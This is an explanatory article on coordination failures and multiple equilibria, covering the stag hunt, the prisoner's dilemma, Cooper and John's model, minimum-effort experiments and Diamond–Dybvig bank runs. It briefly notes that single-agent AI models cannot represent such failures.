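# Coordination failures and multiple equilibria that single-agent models cannot represent

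## What are coordination failures, and what counts as a single-agent model?

A coordination failure occurs when a group has settled into one stable pattern of behaviour although another stable pattern, which every member would prefer, is available. This can happen even when the members are sensible and well informed, because each does the best they can given what the others do, and anyone who moved alone towards the better pattern would be worse off. In the 1980s economists began to use the idea to explain how an economy can stay in a slump, with workers and factories idle at the same time. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because many companies build AI systems and many people use them, while much AI safety research starts from one system and the one party it serves. A model with a single decision-maker ordinarily cannot represent a coordination failure, as a few small tables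 of numbers will show.

### Two equilibria, one better for everyone

Ann and Ben each choose between cooperating and defecting, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 4. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. If both defect, each gets 2.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

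A *best response* is the action that is best for one player, given what the others do. If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so cooperating is her best response. If Ben defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so she should defect. Ben faces the same numbers. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of actions in which no player gains by changing only their own, and two cells of the table qualify: both cooperate, or both defect. In the other two cells either player would gain by switching. (There is also an equilibrium in which the players randomise, which plays no part in the classification that follows.)

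Both players prefer 4 to 2. Economists call such equilibria *Pareto-ranked*, meaning that every player prefers the same one. If Ann and Ben both defect, they are in a *coordination failure*, which is an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another equilibrium of the same game.

Game theorists call this structure an *assurance game* or a *stag hunt*. The second name comes from Rousseau's passage about hunters who can catch a deer only together, while any of them can leave his post to chase a hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns a payoff of 4 to each of two hunters who take the stag, 0 to one who tries alone and 3 to anyone who goes after hare. The table shows a variant in which a hare hunter does a little better without competition, which Skyrms counts as the same game.

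Sensible people may settle for 2 because cooperating is risky. Suppose Ann thinks that Ben will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating then brings her 4*p* on average, and defecting brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better only if *p* is above two thirds. If she has no idea what Ben will do and treats his two actions as equally likely, she defects. The confidence she needs in each player rises quickly with the size of the group. If cooperation brings 4 only when all eleven players cooperate, and Ann treats the other ten players' choices as independent, she will cooperate only if she thinks each of them is more than about 96 per cent likely to do so.

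The players also don't have to do the same thing in the good equilibrium. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives an example in which two farmers, Anil and Bala, choose between rice and cassava, and both do best when they grow different crops. If Anil grows cassava and Bala grows rice, each gets 6. If they swap crops, each gets 4. Both arrangements are equilibria, so farmers in the worse one will stay there unless they switch together.

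### One bad equilibrium

Now raise the payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 5 and leave everything else as it was.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann now gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If he defects, she still gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is her best response in both cases, and the same is true for Ben, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does best by defecting whatever the others do, though all would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

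The players end up with 2 each, as they did in the bad equilibrium of the assurance game. The two cases can look identical from outside, but they call for different remedies. In the assurance game, Ann and Ben need a good reason to expect cooperation from each other, and a credible announcement might be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann would defect even if she were certain that Ben would cooperate, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports critics' objection that the dilemma does not model a problem of cooperation among rational agents, because cooperation is not an equilibrium and the "problem" would therefore have no solution. On the definition above, the prisoner's dilemma is not a coordination failure, because it has no better equilibrium that the players could have reached. The looser term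 *collective-action problem* covers both games, and any other case where individually sensible choices leave a group worse off.

The game people are playing can depend on how far ahead they look. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone and 1 for cooperating alone, with a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one. Players either always defect, or cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for good. Two conditional cooperators can expect 7.5 each in total, while a constant defector who meets one of them can expect 7. Two constant defectors can expect 5 each, while a conditional cooperator who meets one of them can expect 4. Repetition has therefore turned the dilemma into an assurance game, where both pairs of matching plans are equilibria and trust is still a problem because players may settle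 on constant defection. With the payoffs in the table above, the same change happens once the chance of another round exceeds one in three.

### Two equilibria that the players rank differently

Suppose instead that Ann and Ben must exchange files and can each use format X or format Y. Ann already has tools for X, and Ben has tools for Y. If they choose different formats, they cannot work together, and both get nothing.

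| | Ben uses X | Ben uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann uses X** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Each player's best response is to match the other, so there are again two equilibria, but this time Ann prefers one and Ben prefers the other. This is a *conflicting-interest game*, often called "battle of the sexes" in textbooks. Neither equilibrium is a coordination failure, because moving from one to the other would make one player worse off. Ann and Ben can still end up with different formats if each holds out for their favourite. Assurance alone does not prevent this, because both can be sure that the other wants to match and still disagree about the format.

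### Letting one person choose for both

Suppose a third person, Clara, picks both actions in each table to maximize a weighted sum of the two payoffs, with positive weight on each. She compares all four cells, whereas Ann could compare only her own two actions, taking Ben's as given.

In the assurance game Clara picks mutual cooperation. Mutual defection was stable only because neither player could change the other's action, and Clara controls both. She also avoids mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but her choice there depends on how she weights the players. With equal weights she has both cooperate, for a total of 8. If she puts more than four fifths of the weight on Ann, she has Ann defect while Ben cooperates, which gives Ann 5 and Ben nothing. No other outcome would be better for both players. In the conflicting-interest game Clara avoids a mismatch, but the players still prefer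 different formats, and the weights in her objective determine whose preference counts. Equal weights leave her indifferent between the formats, and any extra weight on one player makes her choose the format that player prefers.

All this assumes that Clara has one objective, but a single person may have more than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, who models a hungry person's concern for health and taste for sweets as two players in a prisoner's dilemma. One wants a granola bar and the other wants chocolate gelato, and each can insist or accept orange sherbet as a compromise. If both insist, the person buys nothing, which both players rank below the sherbet. Whether a model is single-agent therefore depends on whether it has a single objective, not on how many people it represents.

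### Externalities and strategic complementarity

An *externality*, which some economists call a spillover, is an effect of one party's action on others that the party does not consider when choosing. *Strategic complementarity* means that when others do more of something, it becomes worthwhile for each player to do more of it too. Reed College's *Coordination Failures* (2020), a set of lecture slides, distinguishes spillovers, which are the effects of other people's actions on our utility, from strategic interaction, which is the effect of those actions on our own choices.

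An externality can occur without complementarity. Suppose Ann and Ben can each pay 3 into a project, and each payment returns 2 to each of them. Paying leaves Ann 1 worse off whether or not Ben pays, so his choice gives her no reason to change hers. But his payment would give her 2, a benefit he ignores when deciding whether to pay. A player may even do less when others do more. When one of two firms with identical products expands, it takes sales from its rival, which usually responds by producing less. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1985), in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, call this case *strategic substitutes*.

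Choosing a side of the road to drive on involves complementarity without an externality. The more drivers keep to the left, the stronger any one driver's reason to keep left. Other drivers' behaviour must affect his payoff, since it influences his choice. But the side that is safest for him is also safest for everyone he meets, so his choice has no effect on others that he fails to count. Driving has two equilibria, left and right, and since they are equally good, drivers have no reason to regret being in either.

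The assurance game has both features. Ben's cooperation makes cooperating worthwhile for Ann, and it raises her payoff whatever she does, from 0 to 4 if she cooperates and from 2 to 3 if she defects. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) shows, in a general model of identical players, that several equilibria can arise only with strategic complementarity, and that if spillovers always run in one direction, those equilibria can be ranked by payoff. Weak complementarity is not enough to produce several equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma table, Ben's cooperation reduces what Ann loses by cooperating from 2 to 1, but she still does better by defecting.

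In Cooper and John's account of a slump, firms and workers in each industry spend their income mostly on what other industries make. If all industries expanded together, each would create customers for the rest. A firm that expanded alone would pay the full cost but receive little of the extra demand, so all firms stay small. Cooper and John add that the problem would vanish if producers and workers consumed only their own output, because whoever decided how much to make would then receive all the benefit.

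### What makes a model single-agent

In a *single-agent model*, one decision-maker with one objective makes the choices, and everything else is part of the environment. The environment can be random and can change in response to the agent's actions, as long as nothing in it adjusts its own strategy to pursue its own goals.

A standard single-agent model in artificial intelligence is the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states, collects rewards and looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) that such a model can only treat other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. For example, an AI system might book restaurant tables for one *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the system and whose goals it should serve. (An operator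 is one kind of *principal*, meaning anyone on whose behalf an AI system acts.) The system may learn the odds of finding a free table at seven o'clock much as it would learn the odds of rain. This simplification is reasonable for one such system, but if thousands of them book at once, the odds depend on what they all do, and the model no longer describes the situation. *One-operator alignment*, research into how to make one AI system do what one operator wants, often starts from this kind of model.

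A two-agent model can still exclude coordination failures. Littman replaced the Markov decision process with a Markov game, where each agent has its own reward, but studied only two agents with directly opposed goals. He noted that this restriction rules out cooperation. When one agent's gain is always the other's loss, no outcome can be better than another for both agents.

The best-known example in economics is the *representative agent*, an imagined individual whose choices stand for those of a whole population. A macroeconomist who uses one replaces millions of households with a single consumer who maximises a single objective. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that economists should view unemployment as a coordination failure, and that representative-agent models are particularly ill suited to studying it. Such models contain almost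 no activity that needs coordinating. In the version he describes, one individual owns the only firm and consumes what it produces. This is very nearly the condition under which Cooper and John's slump cannot happen.

A coordination failure can occur even when everyone is identical. Ann and Ben have identical payoffs in the assurance game, and Cooper and John's players are identical too. A thousand identical people who choose separately can all be stuck at 2, whereas one person choosing for all of them would move them to 4. A single-agent model also loses variety, since one consumer cannot be both rich and poor. Variety matters for much of economics, and Kirman has other criticisms that depend on it, but its loss is not why single-agent models miss coordination failures.

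## Why can a lone optimiser not get stuck in a bad equilibrium?

Clara, who chose both players' actions, avoided mutual defection in the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma. This did not depend on the particular payoffs in those tables. Anyone who controls every action and has a single objective will avoid an outcome if another available one is better for everyone, as long as the objective rises when everyone's payoff does. The proof is short, but its conditions are easy to overlook.

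### The proof

Let a plan *x* specify everybody's actions, and let W(*x*) be its value by Clara's objective. A plan is optimal if no available plan has a higher value. If *x* and *y* are both optimal, neither has a higher value than the other, so W(*x*) = W(*y*). Clara may have several optimal plans, as she did with the two file formats under equal weights, but none of them is worse than another by her objective.

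Now suppose W rises whenever every player's payoff rises. If everyone does better under *y* than under *x*, then W(*y*) is higher than W(*x*), so Clara will not choose *x*.

A Nash equilibrium has to meet a weaker condition than a lone optimiser's choice, because it doesn't have to be better than the other equilibria. This is why mutual defection can be an equilibrium in the assurance game, even though it gives each player a payoff of 2 and mutual cooperation would give each of them 4.

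A modeller who replaces a whole economy with one optimising agent has therefore ruled out coordination failures from the start. The economist David Glasner argues in *Representative Agents, Homunculi and Faith-Based Macroeconomics* (2015) that a macroeconomic phenomenon must involve more than one agent's decision, even if that agent is an all-knowing central planner. In another passage, which Kling quotes in *A Problem with Modern Macro*, he adds that a coordination failure in such a model would mean the representative agent was irrational. This restates the proof, since an agent who could have had 4 and took 2 has made a mistake.

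Kirman suggests that economists adopted the representative individual partly because it gave them a unique equilibrium. They wanted to predict a policy's effect by comparing the equilibrium before it with the one after, which makes little sense if there are several. Sonnenschein, Debreu and Mantel had shown that the usual assumptions about individual consumers do not guarantee a unique equilibrium for a market as a whole. A single textbook consumer does have one, so modellers assumed that the economy behaved like a single consumer. The multiple equilibria that worried them were sets of market prices in a perfectly competitive economy, which are all efficient and so are not coordination failures, but the same assumption rules out coordination failures too.

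### Four conditions

The first condition is that the optimiser has full control. A finance minister who sets a tax is a lone optimiser, but citizens still decide how to respond. If their responses form a game with two equilibria, they can settle in the worse one even if the minister chooses the best possible tax.

Clara also needs one consistent objective. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she has no optimal plan. If she wants one thing today and will want another tomorrow, her present and future selves are in effect two players, like the two concerns of Kavka's hungry shopper. Even with a consistent objective, she may choose what is worse for everyone else unless her objective agrees with other people's preferences whenever they are unanimous. A representative individual's objective may not meet this condition. Kirman reports an example by Jerison in which the representative buys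 exactly what two consumers buy between them, yet prefers one situation to another when both consumers prefer the reverse.

Clara must search all the plans, not just those near the current one. In the assurance game, the two players' payoffs add up to 8 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 4 if neither does. If Clara starts from mutual defection, changes one action at a time and keeps only improvements, she will stop at once, because either change lowers the total from 4 to 3.

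A planner who moves everyone together can still get stuck in a bad equilibrium if she takes only small steps. In an example from Foley (2015), *Social Interaction Models and Keynes' Macroeconomics*, with the separate externality terms set to zero, each person chooses a number between −1.5 and 1.5. The payoff is that number, plus twice its product with everyone else's number, minus half its square. There are equilibria at −1.5, −1 and 1.5, which pay 1.875, 0.5 and 4.875. If everyone is at −1.5 and the planner tries −1.4 for all of them, each person's payoff falls to 1.54. She will therefore stay at −1.5, although 1.5 pays more than twice as much.

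Finally, the value of a plan must not depend on what other people expected the plan to be. A bank with a sound plan can still fail if depositors withdraw their money because they expect it to fail. The same plan therefore has one value if depositors expect failure and another if they don't, and choosing the best plan does not determine which value the bank's managers get.

### Cooper and John's model

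Cooper and John compared players' separate choices with a planner's choice in a model with any number of identical players. Each player chooses a level of some action, such as effort or output. Let V(*a*, *e*) be the payoff of a player who chooses *a* while all the others choose *e*. V₁ is the rate at which her payoff changes as she raises her own action, and V₂ is the rate at which it changes as all the others raise theirs.

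A player who has found her best response cannot gain from a small change in either direction, so V₁ = 0. Cooper and John assume that V₁ falls as her action rises, so this point is a maximum. In a symmetric equilibrium everyone chooses the same *e* and nobody wants to change, so V₁(*e*, *e*) = 0.

When Clara raises *e* slightly for everyone at once, each player's payoff changes by V₁ because of the player's own action and by V₂ because of the others'. If her best choice is not at the edge of the possible range, it therefore satisfies V₁ + V₂ = 0. This condition differs from the players' only by V₂, the externality.

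Strategic complementarity depends on V₁₂, the change in V₁ when the others do more. If V₁₂ is positive, the best response rises with *e*.

### When there can be several equilibria

Cooper and John show in their Proposition 1 that several symmetric equilibria require strategic complementarity. The reason can be seen from a player's reaction curve, which plots the player's best response on the vertical axis against the others' action on the horizontal axis. A symmetric equilibrium is a point where the curve meets the 45-degree line, because there the best response to *e* is *e* itself. A curve that never rises can cross that line only once.

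The best-response curve must rise quite steeply. Suppose there are equilibria at 0.2 and 0.8. Between them, the others' action and the best response both rise by 0.6, so the average slope is 1. The slope must therefore be at least 1 somewhere in between, which means that players there respond to an increase by others with at least an equal increase of their own.

A steep stretch in the best-response curve does not guarantee multiple equilibria, because it may lie away from the 45-degree line. Suppose a player's best response is 0.6 when others choose anything up to 0.2, rises to 0.75 as they go from 0.2 to 0.3, and stays at 0.75 after that. The slope reaches 1.5, but the curve is well above the 45-degree line during the rise and crosses it only once, at 0.75. If the slope is above 1 at an equilibrium, however, there must be other equilibria. The curve crosses from below the line to above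 it at that point, and Cooper and John assume that it begins above the line and ends below it, so it must also cross somewhere on each side.

Proposition 1 covers only equilibria in which everyone does the same thing, so it does not cover the example of Anil and Bala. They had two ranked equilibria in which they grew different crops, and neither had more reason to grow rice when the other did.

The slope condition also assumes that people can vary their action by small amounts. Ball and Romer (1987), in *Sticky Prices As Coordination Failure*, studied a yes-or-no choice in which each producer decides, after a change in the money supply, whether to pay a small fixed cost to change its price. When other producers change theirs, its desired price moves further from its old one, so paying the cost becomes more worthwhile. Nobody adjusts after a small shock and everybody adjusts after a large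 one, but for shocks of intermediate size both outcomes are equilibria. If a 1 per cent rise in the general price level raises a producer's desired price by only 0.5 per cent, the largest shock with two equilibria is, by Ball and Romer's approximation, twice the smallest. Any positive response creates a range of shocks with two equilibria, although the range is narrow when the response is weak.

### What the externality does

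Proposition 2 is that a symmetric equilibrium is inefficient if there is an externality at that point. At an equilibrium V₁ is zero, so a small change in a player's own action barely affects her payoff. If V₂ is positive, a small increase by everyone else raises her payoff. All the players would therefore benefit from doing slightly more together, but none has a reason to do more alone. If V₂ is negative, as it may be when fishing boats share a stock of fish, they would all benefit from doing slightly less.

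Cooper and John also show, in Proposition 3, that when the externality is positive at an equilibrium, a planner's solution exists at some higher level of action. They define a planner's solution as a local maximum, so there may be several, and only a planner who compares them all is sure to find the best.

By Proposition 4, everyone prefers equilibria with higher action if the externality is positive at every level of action. As players move along the reaction curve from a low equilibrium to a high one, a player gains because the others do more. Her own adjustment has no first-order effect on her payoff, because she is already at her best response, where V₁ is zero. Her payoff therefore rises throughout.

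The ranking can fail if the externality changes sign. In Foley's example, an increase in others' numbers benefits people whose own number is positive and harms those whose own number is negative. The equilibrium at −1 therefore has a higher action but a lower payoff than the one at −1.5.

### A worked example

Suppose that actions run from 0 to 1, and that a player's best response when all the others choose *e* is

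b(*e*) = *e* − (*e* − 0.2)(*e* − 0.5)(*e* − 0.8).

The payoff function V(*a*, *e*) = b(*e*) × *a* − *a*²/2 gives this best response. The first term is the return to the player's action, which depends on what others do, and the second is the cost of effort. V₁ is b(*e*) − *a*, which is zero when *a* = b(*e*).

At an equilibrium, b(*e*) equals *e*, so the product of the three brackets must be zero. This happens when *e* is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Each player's payoff at an equilibrium is *e*² − *e*²/2, or *e*²/2.

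| Everyone's action | Is it an equilibrium? | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes, stable | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | Yes, unstable | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | Yes, stable | 0.32 |
| 1 | No | 0.42 |

The slope of the reaction curve is 0.82 at the two stable equilibria (0.2 and 0.8) and 1.09 at the middle one (0.5). If everyone starts at 0.5 and the others slip to 0.49, a player's best response is slightly below 0.49. The others then have a reason to go lower still, and the group drifts down to 0.2. A slip upwards from 0.5 takes the group to 0.8 in the same way. Small disturbances around 0.2 and 0.8 die out.

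If Clara chooses one action for everybody, she will pick 1. The payoff from a common action rises as the action increases from 0 to 1, the top of the range, where the payoff is 0.42 and V₁ + V₂ is still positive. The players would not stay at 1 if they chose separately. When all the others choose 1, a player's best response is 0.92, which gives a payoff of 0.4232. The gain is tiny, but everyone has the same reason to cut back, and successive best responses take them down to 0.8.

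A group at 0.2 therefore gets 0.40 less per player than Clara could give it. Coordination failure accounts for 0.30 of this, the payoff gap between the two stable equilibria. The players could recover it without any change in their incentives if they all came to expect 0.8. The externality accounts for the other 0.10, the payoff gap between 0.8 and 1, which would remain even if everyone were certain that the others would cooperate. The loss in the prisoner's dilemma is of this second kind.

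The remedies differ in how long a subsidy must last. Suppose the government pays each player a small amount *s* per unit of action and funds it with an equal tax on everyone, whatever they do. Each best response rises by *s*. Between 0.2 and 0.5 the reaction curve is at most about 0.0104 below the 45-degree line, so a subsidy just above 0.0104 removes the two lower equilibria. Players who keep adjusting to one another will then climb to about 0.85, and when the subsidy ends they will fall back to 0.8 and stay there. Keeping them at 1, however, takes a permanent subsidy of 0.08. Foley describes a similar jump in asset markets, where an outside stimulus makes a stable and an unstable equilibrium merge and disappear, and the market moves suddenly to the remaining equilibrium.

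Some economies have no gap of the second kind, because the best equilibrium is also what a planner would choose. Cooper and John give a version of a model by the economist Peter Diamond, in which people must decide whether to make a good before they know if they will meet someone to trade it with. Producing is pointless if nobody else does it, but everyone finds a partner if everyone produces, so both outcomes are equilibria. In the second, the externality is zero, because nobody could make a partner any easier to find. People in that economy can still lose a great deal from coordination failure if they end up in the equilibrium where nobody produces.

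### The multiplier

Complementarity also magnifies small changes. Suppose the group is at 0.2 and a subsidy of 0.001 raises each player's best response by 0.001, given what the others do. Because the others raise their actions too, each player's best response rises by another 0.82 of that amount, then by 0.82 of the second increase, and so on. The increases add up to 0.001/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.0056, which is more than five times what each player's increase would have been if the others had not changed their actions.

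Cooper and John show in their Proposition 6 that this *multiplier effect* occurs if and only if there is strategic complementarity. Near a stable equilibrium, the multiplier is 1/(1 − slope). With strategic substitutes, the slope is negative and the multiplier is below 1, because players partly offset one another's changes.

An economy can have a multiplier and only one equilibrium. If the reaction curve has a slope of one half everywhere, the multiplier is 2, but the curve crosses the 45-degree line only once. Cooper and John obtain a slope of one half in an example with two industries, where firms in each industry spend half of their income on the other's product. Output that rises and falls together across many industries is evidence of complementarity, but economists would therefore need to know more about the reaction curve to conclude that the economy is in the worse of two equilibria.

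### Bryant's minimum-effort economy

*A Simple Rational Expectations Keynes-type Model* (Bryant, 1983) presents a particularly clear case of coordination failure. As Cooper and John describe it, people contribute effort to a shared production process, and the amount each can consume depends only on the lowest effort anyone supplies. Similarly, a group carrying a long table can go no faster than its slowest member.

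If everyone else supplies the same effort, a player gains nothing by supplying more. If she supplies less, she saves effort but reduces everyone's consumption, including her own. Up to a certain level *ê*, the lost consumption matters more to her than the saved effort, so her best response is to match the others. Every common level of effort from zero to *ê* is therefore an equilibrium. The reaction curve lies on the 45-degree line over that range, and everyone prefers the equilibria with higher effort.

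Clara would choose *ê*, which is also an equilibrium. The whole loss in Bryant's economy therefore comes from coordination failure, and people who were sure that everyone else would choose *ê* would choose it too, without a subsidy or fine.

In a later chapter, Bryant adopts the economist Leigh Tesfatsion's definition, under which a coordination failure occurs when people miss gains they could all make by changing together, because no one has an incentive to change alone. This definition is broader than the one used here, as it would also cover the gap between 0.8 and 1 in the worked example and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The two definitions agree in the minimum-effort economy.

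### Do people really get stuck?

The theory does not predict which equilibrium people will reach. Everyone in Bryant's economy can see that *ê* is best, so sensible people might be expected to choose it. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested this with undergraduates at Texas A&M University. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design in detail.

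In each round every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. The payoff was 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own effort. The experimenters then announced the lowest effort, and the next round began. These are some of the payoffs:

| Own effort | Lowest in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
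| **7** | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| **4** | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| **1** | – | – | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same number, nobody can gain by changing alone, so there are seven equilibria of this kind. They pay from 70 cents to $1.30.

In groups of 14 to 16, choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of the students were choosing 1, and it was the most common choice in every session. Someone choosing for the whole group would have picked 7 for everyone and nearly doubled the students' earnings.

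To check that the students had understood the game, the experimenters made effort free for some of the same groups, so that choosing 7 could never cost anything. This time 84 per cent chose 7 in the first round and 96 per cent did so by the fifth. When the experimenters restored the original payoffs, effort collapsed again, and by the fifth round 84 per cent chose the lowest level. The students could evidently see which outcome was best, but five rounds of success did not make them trust one another once choosing 7 could cost them again.

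Group size mattered a great deal. Some students went on to play the same game in pairs (in one case a group of three). When they kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but their choices showed no clear trend when they had a new partner each round.

The payoffs help to explain the difference. Suppose a student considers only 1 and 7, and expects the others to choose between the same two numbers. Choosing 7 instead of 1 gains her 60 cents if everyone else chooses 7 and loses her 60 cents otherwise, so she should choose 7 only if she thinks it more likely than not that all the others will. As in the assurance game with eleven players, she needs far more confidence in each person when the group is large. With 15 others who choose independently, she must be over 95 per cent sure of each one, compared with a little over 50 per cent for a single partner.

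This explains cautious choices in the first round. Crawford argues that learning explains the later ones. In a large group, a single low choice makes low effort pay better than high effort, so students who copy whatever has been paying will move down. With randomly drawn pairs and two effort levels, high effort can keep paying better as long as enough of the population chooses it. He also compares these results with a related experiment by the same researchers, in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort, so one careless player could not ruin the outcome. Groups of nine nearly always settled at the median of their first round, so the equilibrium they reached depended on where they started.

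### What raises effort

Other researchers reproduced the collapse with groups as small as six, and many then looked for ways to prevent it. Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the results in *When and Why?*. Effort rises when it costs less, when the best equilibrium pays more, and when the group is smaller. It also rises when people have more low-stakes rounds in which to experiment, or can raise their effort in smaller steps. Groups that start small and grow slowly can continue to coordinate well if newcomers know the group's history.

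Talking helps players coordinate, even when their promises are not binding. In one set of two-player stag hunts, coordination failures persisted when only one player could send a message but disappeared when both could. Charging people to take part also restored high effort. One explanation is that a fee can turn the safe, low-effort choice into a certain loss. People avoid certain losses and may expect others to do the same.

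Keeping the same partner affects how people play even before they have learned anything from earlier rounds. In another stag hunt that Devetag and Ortmann review, 60 per cent of players took the risky cooperative action in the first round when they knew they would keep their partner, compared with 30 per cent when partners changed. A player who expects to meet the same person again has a reason to accept an early loss to show that she is willing to cooperate.

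Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They point out that people outside the laboratory can usually talk, watch each other and interact repeatedly, all of which the early experiments restricted. They cite an experiment in which people played 75 stag hunts with slightly different payoffs. By the last ten rounds, about 90 per cent of choices were cooperative, even in games where the safe action had the higher expected payoff against a partner equally likely to choose either action.

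The experiments show that people can escape these traps in many ways. It is harder to say whether they usually do so outside the laboratory, because that depends on how often real groups have the advantages on the list. The experiments did not measure this, and Devetag and Ortmann complain that researchers have paid little attention to the question.

Partial versions of those advantages may also help little. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, Deck and Nikiforakis (2012) let players watch one another's choices in real time. Almost all groups reached the best equilibrium when everyone could see everyone else. Players in a virtual circle who could see only their immediate neighbours did no better than players who could see nobody. In a minimum-effort game, a player who trusts both neighbours can still waste her effort if someone on the far side of the circle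 chooses a lower one.

In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) described coordination failures in the minimum-effort game as "robust and persistent". They let players talk before the game and gradually commit to what they said. In theory, only the efficient outcome should then occur. In their experiment, this raised earnings significantly and led to more efficient outcomes than several kinds of non-binding talk.

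## How can a sound bank fail because depositors expect it to?

Depositors can make a sound bank fail by expecting one another to withdraw, much as the students in the minimum-effort experiments lost a few dollars by expecting too little of one another. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, described a bank whose assets carry no risk but which fails if its depositors come to expect a run. Earlier economists such as Irving Fisher had explained runs as depositors hurrying to withdraw what they could after a bank's investments went bad. Diamond and Dybvig's model has no bad investments, so only a change in expectations can start a run.

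### What the bank does for its depositors

The numbers here come from *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007), a simpler exposition of the same model. A hundred people have $1 each to invest. The only available asset turns $1 into $2 if they hold it for two periods, but returns $1 if they sell it after one. Twenty-five of them will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The investors can't buy ordinary insurance against needing money early, because they couldn't prove the need to an insurer.

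The bank offers something close to insurance. It invests each depositor's dollar in the asset and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. If 25 people withdraw early, the bank sells $32 of assets to pay them. The remaining $68 grows to $136, which gives the 75 patient depositors $1.813 each. The average payout is $1.68, compared with $1.75 for people who hold the asset themselves, but the gap between early and late payouts is much smaller. The depositors in Diamond's example dislike risk enough to prefer the bank.

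### The tipping point

The bank can't tell who really needs money early, so patient depositors may withdraw early too. Suppose one of them expects a fraction *f* of all depositors to do so. The bank will have to sell 1.28*f* of every dollar of assets. What remains will double, and those who waited will share it, so each will get

2(1 − 1.28*f*)/(1 − *f*).

A patient depositor should withdraw if waiting would pay her less than 1.28. Multiplying out gives 2 − 2.56*f* < 1.28 − 1.28*f*, which simplifies to *f* > 0.5625. She should therefore withdraw if she expects more than 56.25 per cent of depositors to do so.

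| Number who withdraw early | Assets the bank must sell | Payout to each person who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $64.00 | $1.44 |
| 56 | $71.68 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $72.96 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $89.60 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | all $100 | nothing |

Two different expectations are self-fulfilling here. If everyone expects 25 withdrawals, patient depositors wait because they prefer $1.81 later to $1.28 now, and there are 25 withdrawals. If everyone expects a run, waiting pays nothing, so everyone withdraws. The previous section's reaction curve therefore jumps from 25 to 100 at the tipping point and meets the 45-degree line on each side of the jump.

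In a run, the bank can pay 78 people in full before its money is gone. Everyone would prefer the other equilibrium, even the people who need money early, because they would be certain to get their $1.28. The run is therefore a coordination failure in the strict sense. It is also worse for people than having no bank, because holding the asset directly would have guaranteed them at least $1.

Small doubts don't start a run, because a patient depositor who expects 27 withdrawals will still wait. A run requires something that shifts nearly everyone's expectations at once. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. Even readers who know the story is false may withdraw, because they expect other readers to believe it. He also thinks a large lobby is useful because it keeps queues off the street, where passers-by may conclude that a run has begun.

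A bank could rule out runs by paying early withdrawers only $1 per dollar deposited, but its customers would then gain nothing from using it. Diamond and Dybvig show that if the bank pays early withdrawers any more than that, a run is an equilibrium.

### If one person owned every account

Now suppose one person owns all hundred accounts and needs the money from 25 of them early. She withdraws $32 and leaves the rest to grow, because each extra dollar she took out early would cost her two dollars later. Diamond and Dybvig's bank serves customers in order until it runs out of money, so what customers get depends on their place in the queue. The sole depositor has no one to get ahead of, so she has no reason to hurry. She also doesn't have to forecast total withdrawals, because she decides them.

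In this example, one patient depositor who owns half the deposits is enough to prevent a run. If everyone else withdraws, the bank sells $64 of assets and the remaining $36 grows to $72. She then gets $1.44 for each dollar of her $50, so she does better by waiting whatever the others do. If the other patient depositors know this, they can also count on at least $1.44 per dollar by waiting, so they will wait too.

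### Insurance that nobody claims

A bank with many depositors can get the same result by announcing that it will stop paying out after 25 withdrawals. Patient depositors then know they will receive $1.81 if they wait, however many people try to withdraw early, so they leave their money in and the bank never has to turn anyone away. Any limit between 25 and 56 withdrawals would also work.

Suspending withdrawals works less well if the number of people who need money early varies. If a bank stops after 25 withdrawals and 30 people need cash, five of them go without. Before the government insured deposits, American banks often suspended withdrawals, and Diamond and Dybvig cite the historians Friedman and Schwartz on how much people disliked it.

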